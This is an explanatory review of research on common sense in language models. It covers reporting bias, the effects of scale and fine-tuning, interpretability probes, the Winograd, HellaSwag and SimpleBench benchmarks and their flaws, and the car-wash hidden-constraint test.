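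One reason for the bias is that a speaker who wants to be informative leaves out what the listener can infer. Another is that people write about what interests them. People hardly ever state some facts, for instance that an object can't be in two places at once.

But Gordon and Van Durme also pointed out that people reveal this knowledge indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. Nobody would bother to write "the tree had no branches" unless trees usually had them, and "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day. Verbs also help, because the things people say they threw or carried are mostly smaller than they are. A program that counts phrases misses most of these clues, but a model trained to predict the next word from all the preceding text can predict better by using them.

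### Do larger models overcome the bias?

Colours make a good test, because hardly anyone mentions the colour of a banana unless it is the wrong one. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, gave green as the usual colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models of different sizes for the typical colours of 521 objects, with eleven colours to choose from. They compared the answers with people's judgements and with how often each colour appears next to the object's name in the books. These are the results for four sizes of GPT-3, after five examples in the prompt:

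| Parameters (estimated) | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Picking the colour that appears most often with an object in the books is right 36.3% of the time. As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first moved closer to both the book counts and people's answers. The largest model's answers were closer still to people's, but no closer to the book counts. For objects with only one typical colour, such as carrots, the largest model was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the book counts.

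The experiment shows that a larger model doesn't necessarily copy the bias more faithfully, although many researchers had expected it to. It doesn't prove that the model worked out the colours from indirect clues, because the book counts cover only adjacent words and the training text might state an object's colour in a longer passage. All these models are from 2022 or earlier.

Models that learn from captioned pictures have had more trouble. People are more likely to caption a picture "a cat and a dog" than to say which animal is on the left. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the two billion captions in a popular collection really describe where things are. They tested models trained on such captions by asking whether one household object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. The smallest model scored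 30.6% and one of the largest scored 26.0%, while random guessing would score 25%.

The title of their paper is too strong, though. Another model in their comparison, LLaVA-1.5, improved from 37.6% to 61.7% on the same test when its size roughly doubled, although it barely improved on counting and time and got worse on negation. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on positions but only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI has kept o1's training data secret, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its performance came from size and how much from better data.

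An easy remedy is to ask people for what they usually leave out. When Kamath and colleagues gave people the usual instructions for captioning 100 pictures, two captions contained a useful negation and two included something about before or after. When the researchers asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

### Teaching after pretraining

After pretraining, developers teach a model more as a school would, by showing it good answers, grading the answers it gives and setting it exercises. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and the later lessons mainly teach it how to present them.

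The hypothesis is vague until somebody says how much teaching counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this by the length of a computer program:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with access to the model θ

If a model already contains what a task needs, a short program is enough to get it out. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest such program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. In experiments, a program as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could adapt a model to do well on some tasks. A model fresh from pretraining could also reach strong results, but getting the most out of it typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Further training cut the size needed by several orders of magnitude.

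This is good evidence that later training makes abilities easier to reach, at least in mathematics, translation and following instructions, the three tasks studied. But later training may also do more than that. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that an untaught model given only the superficial part of the later training still fell short of the fully trained model on mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness. The effect also depends on the kind of teaching.

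**Written demonstrations**, which are example answers for a model to imitate, are a poor way to teach it new facts. In a controlled experiment, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than they learned to use familiar ones. Once the models had learned the unfamiliar facts, they made up more false answers to other questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets this as the new facts making the model forget old ones.

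Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, took 3,468 training conversations written by volunteers, split the answers into single claims, and questioned a small model about each claim before any fine-tuning. It already knew 79.4% of the claims that needed factual knowledge. The researchers then removed the unknown claims and trained the model on the rest. When the model was asked for short biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But it declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from four, and the total number of correct claims fell by half. The model had learned to guess less, which is useful but doesn't add to what it knows.

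Demonstrations may still improve a skill. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, the model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, but with the usual mixture it rose only to 50.7%. A similar approach would be worth trying with hidden constraints, for instance by showing a model many answers that check a plan's unstated assumptions.

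**Human preference** carries much less information. People see two answers and choose the better one, and the developers train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Each choice carries at most one bit, so 100,000 choices amount to at most 12.5 kilobytes. Turing made the same objection to teaching by reward and punishment. These choices can't supply millions of everyday facts, but they can help a model give the better of the answers it can already produce. Similarly, the filter that West and colleagues trained on people's judgements removed bad statements from GPT-3's output but added nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after all their later training, so their results can't show how much of the change came from preferences.

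A stronger model's answers can contain facts that the model being trained lacks, and they are easy to produce in large numbers. But the model being trained can also inherit the stronger model's gaps and mistakes. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text and was instructed to include the number and location of objects. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the training examples, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% involved actually counting something in the picture. Some descriptions placed objects on the left when they were on the right. A stronger model that learned from human writing can also leave out obvious facts, as people often do.

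**Textbook-like synthetic data** is text that a language model writes to train other models, often as explanations and exercises on chosen topics. Developers can use far more of it in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, largely on synthetic text meant to teach common sense, and reported results comparable to those of models five times its size. They started from random weights, so the synthetic text seems to have added knowledge rather than drawn out what the model already had. The model that wrote the text, however, had learned mostly from human writing.

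### Marcus and Davis's case

In 2015, Marcus and Davis argued that common sense was still a central unsolved problem, that no existing technique would be enough by itself, and that researchers needed better tests. Ten years later, they thought much of this still held. Their January 2025 essay, *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, criticises three popular approaches.

Marcus and Davis begin with physical simulation, which video games use to make things fall and collide. In their view, it works well only if the task is to predict what happens, there is an accurate physical model, the shapes and positions are known precisely, and a precise prediction is useful. Everyday problems often don't meet these conditions. If you drop a marble into a box, close the lid and carry the box to the kitchen, anyone can tell that the marble is in the kitchen. A simulator would need the size of the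 box and the path you took, neither of which matters. Marcus and Davis once worked out a logical model for reasoning about containers with so little information, but they admit it was hardly elegant.

It's less clear how far this counts against the world models LeCun favours. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict an abstract description, so it doesn't need exact measurements, but it is still built for prediction. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that psychologists also disagree about whether people run something like a simulation in their heads or rely on rules of thumb.

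Marcus and Davis object that scaled-up language models don't reason reliably about things in space and time. When Davis tested an OpenAI model in 2024, its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Marcus and Davis also found that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, produced scenes that looked good but went wrong when, for example, a person blew out a candle or tore a sheet of paper in half. They compared the results to collages, because nothing in the system divides the scene into objects with lasting properties. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* supports part of this, noting that how realistic a video looks is only weakly related to whether its physics is right.

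Marcus and Davis acknowledge that newer models don't make the specific mistakes they found in GPT-3 in 2020. The moon and pendulum failures were new when they wrote the essay, which mentions no model that got them right. They reply to anyone who fixes such mistakes that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found".

This is a fair reply to a developer who patches one question at a time, but new examples would keep appearing even if models had become very reliable. If people asked a model 100 million everyday questions a day and it got one in 10,000 wrong, it would make 10,000 mistakes a day. Telling a brittle system from one that rarely fails requires measuring how often it fails on questions its developers haven't seen, and Marcus and Davis's examples don't provide that rate.

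### The case that text was enough

Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models can abstract some physical common sense from text alone, and called the usual criticism of scale misleading. Even sceptics have made some concessions. Communications of the ACM quotes Leora Morgenstern, a specialist in common-sense reasoning, on a challenge in which programs had to work out what pronouns refer to. Contrary to what the organisers first expected, the statistics of a huge collection of sentences contained the information needed. She thought this reflected some part of common-sense knowledge, but still denied that the programs had common sense.

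A more moderate view is that models need both scale and teaching. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 300 papers and concluded that many kinds of reasoning appear only when a large enough model also gets suitable fine-tuning and prompts. This fits the evidence on later training, but it also means a model may have the relevant knowledge and not use it when someone words the question differently.

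### Looking inside

Correct answers alone can't show whether a model represents the situation or has only learned which words go together, so researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see if the answer changes.

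In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Llama model with 3 billion parameters represents space, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Their probes identified the positions almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, "above" and "below" had nearly opposite directions, and adding "above" to "left" gave roughly the direction for "above and to the left". They also report that the model uses these directions in its predictions.

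The pattern is much weaker in the full set of activations, where "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees away from being exact opposites, compared with 6 degrees in the reduced version. The sentences also contained the words the probes had to identify. The study is decent evidence that the model relates the meanings of spatial words to each other, but weak evidence that it keeps a map of a scene.

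The evidence on beliefs is stronger. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the people believes is in a container. The researchers suspected that a model records the order in which people, containers and drinks appear, finds the position of the right drink, and then looks up which drink it is.

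To test this, the researchers took activations from a story where the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They put them into a story where the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. When the activations came from the middle layers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the answer changed to beer. Beer was wrong for both stories, but it is what you would expect if the activations meant "the drink that came first". Activations from later layers changed the answer to tea, as if the model had by then looked up the drink itself.

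A simple association between words can't easily explain this. But the stories all followed a template, and the researchers used only 80 that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment shows how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often it does.

Language models develop some of the mechanisms behind common sense without being explicitly taught. *Mechanist* (2026) traces how a small model learns to distinguish a fact from what somebody believes about it. Certain attention heads, components that pick out relevant earlier words, began making this distinction during pretraining, at about the same time as the ability appeared.

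Models also seem to distinguish what could happen from what couldn't. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared activations for events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (nonsense). They averaged the differences in activations between two kinds of event over many pairs, which gave them a direction they could use to sort new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as, or much better than, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the sentences. Smaller models did worse. The distinction between improbable and impossible, which young children also find hard, was the last to develop.

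The probabilities that models give to sentences can be badly wrong. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that under some conditions every model tested did worse than chance. The models rated "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" as more likely than the same sentence with "explorer", probably because brakes have more to do with cars. Both this study and that of Lepori and colleagues included Gemma 2 models, and Lepori's method did better than sentence probabilities even on pairs designed to mislead in this way. So a model can contain the information that an event is impossible and still rate it as more likely than a possible one. Marcus and Davis complain about this unreliability, but its cause is different from the one they proposed in 2020, which was that GPT-3 had learned only how words relate to one another.

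## How is common sense tested, and do the tests measure it?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, to measure how often models get everyday questions wrong. The best-known benchmark for common sense is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. Its standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." When asked what is too large, almost everyone says the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

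Grammar can't explain the difference, because both sentences have the same structure. The reader has to know that something won't fit in a container if it is too large or the container is too small. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas, after a similar pair in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The two sentences in a schema differ by only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to.

Levesque and his collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wanted a test that a program couldn't pass using word statistics alone, so they tried to exclude sentences that word associations would solve. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could work out what "it" refers to by counting how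 often words appear together. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) discusses a version in which the vehicle is a delivery truck, which has no such link with speed.

The pairs were a second safeguard. The test was to contain only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would be right about the small suitcase and wrong about the large trophy, so it would score 50% on average. So would a program relying on any other clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes, whereas people score about 95%.

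### How the challenge fell

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six programs in the only competition, on 60 similar problems taken from published texts | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned by Vid Kocijan and others | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Another language model, on a related collection | 89.0% |
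| November 2019 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 90.1% |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports the 2018 score, which was barely better than chance. If ten programs guessed at random on a test this small, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Most of the programs in the 2016 competition relied on written knowledge that covered only what the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on new examples.

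Davis and Morgenstern helped to build the Winograd Schema Challenge and later co-wrote the account of its defeat. They and their coauthors concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had wrongly assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program must do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks instead of progress on understanding. The challenge also covered very little of everyday life. Only one schema was about what people know about each other's beliefs, and hardly any involved crafts such as knitting.

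Some schemas contained the clues that the rules were meant to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and "it" has to be repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs, but not trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences in the usual set of 273. These can't account for the final score of 90.1%, which is 246 correct answers. Even if a model got all 37 easy sentences right, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or about 89%.

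Contamination, where test items appear in the training data, is harder to rule out. Articles about AI have quoted the trophy sentence hundreds of times. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on contamination, leftover clues and lenient marking, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems.

A model that gets both sentences right in pairs it has never seen must have learned something about how the changed word fits with the rest of the sentence. So Kocijan and colleagues seem too harsh when they say that success at the challenge isn't guaranteed to be progress towards common sense. But the model may be unable to use what it has learned for anything except pronouns, especially if its developers fine-tuned it on that task.

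### Larger tests and adversarial filtering

Davis wrote most of the original schemas, at about three an hour. Four later benchmarks are far larger. WinoGrande has about 44,000 items, and PIQA has 21,000, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). In the table below, the HellaSwag item is shortened from *HellaSwag* (2019), and the other three are made up to show the format.

| Benchmark | Task | Example | Answer |
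|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two options | Priya lent Mia her umbrella because ___ already had a raincoat. Priya or Mia? | Priya |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four continuations | A bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. Does he then start shaving, eat on a ladder, scrub the floor with a towel, or wipe someone's face and lead into a man playing a flute? | He starts shaving |
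| PIQA | Choose the better of two ways to do something | To get the last ketchup out of a bottle, do you stand it upside down or upright? | Upside down |
| Social IQA | Choose one of three answers about people's motives and reactions | Tom told the whole class Lena's secret. Does Lena feel betrayed, proud or sleepy? | Betrayed |

People who write thousands of items leave clues in them without noticing. They might, for example, make the right answer longer than the wrong ones. Adversarial filtering, introduced in *SWAG* (2018), uses programs to find and remove such clues. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how the makers of WinoGrande did it:

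1. A language model turns each item into a vector.
2. The filtering program trains many simple classifiers, each on a different random part of the items, to predict the right answers from these vectors.
3. It discards the items that are easiest for the classifiers, choosing only from those that more than 75% of them got right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the remaining items.

This left 12,282 items. The idea is that if a very simple classifier can find the answer, the item probably contains a superficial clue.

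The right endings in HellaSwag came from video descriptions and the how-to site WikiHow. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that looked plausible to a language model. People then checked the items. When HellaSwag came out, people scored about 95% and the best models less than 50%.

Filtering makes a test hard for models like the one used as the filter, so low early scores partly reflect how the items were chosen. Later models quickly narrowed the gap with people. On WinoGrande, the best model at first scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, as *WinoWhat* (2025) reports.

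A model can also learn patterns specific to one benchmark without getting better at others. Models trained on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, scored only 28% on HellaSwag's WikiHow items, where guessing gives 25%. *Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024) describes similar experiments by Ke Shen, a doctoral student, in which RoBERTa did significantly worse on commonsense benchmarks it hadn't trained on. When Shen replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that every option was wrong, the models still rated one option clearly above the others.

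### What is wrong with the tests

Davis later surveyed more than a hundred text-based commonsense benchmarks and found that poor items were a common problem. The most detailed audit of a single benchmark is by Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?* They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check all 10,042 items in the public set that most developers use:

- About 40% of the questions were ungrammatical, including nearly all of those based on videos.
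- In 84.5% of the items, at least one wrong answer was nonsense.
- In 21.1%, another answer was as good as the official one.
- In 3.7%, the official answer was wrong.

The exact percentages depend on Claude's judgement, but the problems are real. In a smaller check in 2023, Edwin Chen estimated that 36% of HellaSwag's items contain errors.

Chizhov and colleagues also removed the questions and had models choose from the answers alone. On average, ten models gave the same answer as before 68% of the time. All ten were right without the question on about 18% of the items. The researchers then ran a similar check on other benchmarks, using a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters:

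| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| Global PIQA, English part | 84.6% | 79.7% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

WinoGrande passes this check because its answers are single words, which give no clue to the correct one without the question. Global PIQA, a newer, hand-corrected version of PIQA, has fewer grammatical mistakes, but a model can still do nearly as well without the questions as with them.

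The test was supposed to show whether a model understands what is likely to follow from a particular situation, and a model that is never given the situation can't show this. The models may still be using common sense, though. Knowing that people don't usually eat on ladders while talking to a camera is everyday knowledge too, and a person taking the test could also use it to rule out an answer.

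Contamination doesn't seem to explain the result. Models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the question, which they wouldn't do if they had memorised the right one. But contamination could still inflate the scores themselves. HellaSwag's and WinoGrande's makers kept the answers to their final test sets private to prevent this, but developers mostly report scores on the public sets.

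Another drawback of multiple choice is that the options show the model what to consider. In the car-wash question, for example, an option that mentions leaving the car at home would point to the hidden constraint. Matt Turek, who ran a US defence research programme on machine common sense, told Communications of the ACM that tasks that require a system to produce its own answer are more informative but hard to mark in large numbers. Of the 104 commonsense benchmarks and tasks that Kocijan and colleagues examined, only one allowed free-form answers, and only to a limited class of questions. Newer tests, such as SimpleBench, BrainBench and the car-wash tests, are aimed more directly at failures that would surprise most people.

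### Do the scores predict anything else?

A faulty benchmark could still be useful if it has predictive validity, meaning that models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, August 2026) is the most thorough test of this. It used 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from six families. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters and dated from 2022 to 2024, so none was near the frontier.

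Gevers and Daelemans tested each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, and on a repaired version of each. Two of the repaired versions reword the items, and the other two leave out bad ones. GoldenSwag, for instance, keeps only about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 public items. The models also did eight other tasks that depend on things people leave unsaid. The researchers added control tests of grammar, of mathematics and logic, and of graduate-level knowledge to see whether the commonsense scores reflected anything more than general ability.

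They compared how the models ranked on different tests with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models come first, second, third and fourth on a benchmark, and the top two swap places on another task. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the order stayed the same, ρ would be 1, and if it were reversed, −1.

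Repairing the benchmarks barely changed the models' rankings, except on WinoWhat, the reworded version of WinoGrande. The repairs made the benchmarks fairer to models that give sensible answers, but didn't make the scores better at predicting performance on the other tasks. WinoGrande's rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those on a test of false beliefs, while WinoWhat's had a correlation of only 0.35.

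The original benchmarks didn't predict how models would rank on the other tasks very well either. Among 23 models, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the two rankings were unrelated. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on another task had about one model in common on average.

Gevers and Daelemans then tried to predict how well models from one family would do on each task, using the results of the other five families. They made predictions from model size and the control tests, and checked whether adding the commonsense scores helped:

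| Task | What the model has to work out | Items | Did commonsense scores help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What somebody mistakenly believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a speaker takes for granted | 201 | Yes, modestly |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two measures |
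| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Yes, on the only usable measure |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No useful prediction |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No useful prediction |

Adding the commonsense scores improved predictions most clearly for False Beliefs, where R² rose from about −0.28 to 0.48. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than using the average score for every model. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. These two tasks may be easier to predict because, like the benchmarks, they require the model to pick the option that fits a described situation.

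But a benchmark's label was a poor guide to which tasks it predicted. If Social IQA measured social common sense, it should predict social tasks best, and PIQA should predict physical ones best. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks of the matching kind than with the others. In a separate analysis that adjusted for model size, family and the control tests, none of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only 23 models, it could easily have missed a real relationship.

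The tasks may also explain some of the weak results. CEI has 31 items, so one item changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, which makes any ranking of 23 models on it unreliable. The researchers scored answers by the probabilities a model gave to the options, so the study doesn't show how well the benchmarks predict what an assistant would write. The study is still a good reason not to treat a high score on one of these benchmarks as evidence of common sense in general, at least for models of this size.

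### Whose common sense?

Every benchmark so far has an answer key, and people often disagree with it. In audits of commonsense benchmarks, people who relabeled the items contradicted up to a quarter of the original answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) argues that these disagreements aren't all mistakes, because people differ about what is obvious. For example, only 12 of 21 people agreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

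They therefore did without an answer key. They used 4,407 statements that 2,046 people in the United States had rated, with about 23 ratings for each statement. The people said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. The researchers put the same two questions to 35 language models and gave each model three scores:

- Consensus is how often the model's own opinion matches the majority's.
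- Awareness is how often it correctly predicts the majority's opinion.
- Commonsensicality is √(consensus × awareness).

A model that agrees with the majority on 80% of the statements and correctly predicts the majority's opinion on 90% has a commonsensicality of √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%.

A similar calculation measures how widely people share a single belief. Out of 22 people, 19 agreed that "experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought that most others would agree. Consensus here is twice the distance between the share who agreed and an even split, 2 × (19/22 − 0.5) = 0.73. Awareness is 21/22 = 0.95, so the statement scores √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83. The score would be 1 if everyone agreed and expected others to agree, and 0 if exactly half agreed.

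The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, had a commonsensicality of 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of the people. But 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of people. Within a family of models, those with ten times as many parameters scored 8.6 points higher on average. Across families, some small models matched much larger ones. The scores did not correlate significantly with users' preferences when they compared models' answers directly.

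Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model's probabilities as the votes of an imaginary population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted this as 90% of the population agreeing. They then measured how commonsensical each statement was in the imaginary population and in the human sample. The highest correlation between the two for any model was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models gave nearly all their probability to one answer even when people were divided, perhaps because their later training had rewarded them for giving a single good answer.

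These results are weaker evidence of everyday competence than the name "commonsensicality" suggests. Almost a third of the statements were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails, and a person can disagree with an aphorism without lacking knowledge they need in daily life. Almost all the models did significantly better on statements of fact and on those about the physical world. The human majority also sets the standard, which could give people an advantage, although the researchers report that the results held when they adjusted the calculation for this. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

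Measuring a model against a population makes sense for manners and opinions, where the right answer depends on whom you ask. It is less suitable for the car-wash question, because the woman's car would stay dirty if she walked, even if most people said she should.

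## Do the strongest models now have common sense?

SimpleBench, one of the newer tests, has 213 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Its makers meant the questions to be easy for people but hard for language models. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. Nine people averaged 83.7%.

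Models have improved quickly on SimpleBench. The 2025 score below comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, the June 2026 record from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the September score from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by Tabbit, a web browser company.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
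| September 2026 (unconfirmed) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Tabbit also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, which would put two models above the human average, but it marks these figures as unverified. In November 2026, the introduction on SimpleBench's website still named Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%. This is only weak evidence against the higher scores, because the introduction has been out of date before. A year earlier, it still gave o1-preview's 41.7% as its example, while the leaderboard on the same page showed Gemini at 76.4%.

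The human average is too uncertain for it to matter much which figure is right. According to Tabbit, nine people answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, even if all nine people were equally good. Both 81.9% and 86.6% are within that margin of the human average, so SimpleBench scores no longer show a clear difference between the best models and ordinary people.

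### The car-wash question

In February 2026, somebody posted on the social network Mastodon that four chat assistants had all recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asking each to choose walking or driving and give a reason. Opper, which ran the test, sells access to models and tools for improving their answers, so it has an interest in showing that models need help.

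Only 11 models answered "drive" when asked once. When asked ten more times, five gave that answer every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. Success didn't depend only on general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times.

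Some models gave the right answer for bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

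Another company, Rapidata, asked about 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the models did better over ten runs. Wunderlich had expected people to do much better. Some were probably clicking without reading, but this can't easily explain all the mistakes, because if those people chose at random, they would have to make up 57% of the 10,000. So many people are probably misled by the short distance too, at least when they are in a hurry. One such mistake doesn't show that a person or a model has no common sense.

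*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) aims for broader coverage with 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. One asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions like the car-wash one were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%.

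Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but had no formal human baseline, and Rapidata's result shows why one is needed. Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run. Without people's answers, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the models or the questions.

The scores for each kind of mistake also depend on very few answers. Tang reports running each question ten times, but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The scores fit three runs, not ten. With five questions for each kind of mistake and three runs, one answer changes a score by 6.7 percentage points. Extra reasoning time lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics by 26.7 points, which is probably four answers out of 15.

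### Removing the constraint

Even a model that says "drive" every time may just have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions, especially now that this one is famous. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking this by also asking about a short trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. Nobody needs a car for that, so the right answer is to walk. A model will change its answer if it said "drive" because the car had to be there, but not if it simply favours driving.

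They call the size of this change selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is p_A − p_R, where p_A is how often the model chooses the action that the hidden constraint requires, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is removed. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that is right every time scores 1 − 0 = 1. Most tests of hidden constraints measure only p_A, so a model that always says "drive" gets a perfect score on them.

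Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, which they call CORE-100. The two versions of a question differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the right action in each version. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times by choosing one of two options. These are the results for five of the models, with S calculated before rounding:

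| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 respected every real constraint, but it also acted as if there were a constraint in 18% of the cases that had none. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Of the ten models, it has the highest rate of respecting real constraints (p_A) but only the fourth-highest selectivity. All ten models acted on nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones.

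To compare selectivity with ordinary accuracy, average the accuracy on the two versions:

(p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

For Opus 4.6 this is 0.91, so a test without the second version would overstate its accuracy by 0.09. For GPT-5.4 the difference is 0.11, the largest of the ten.

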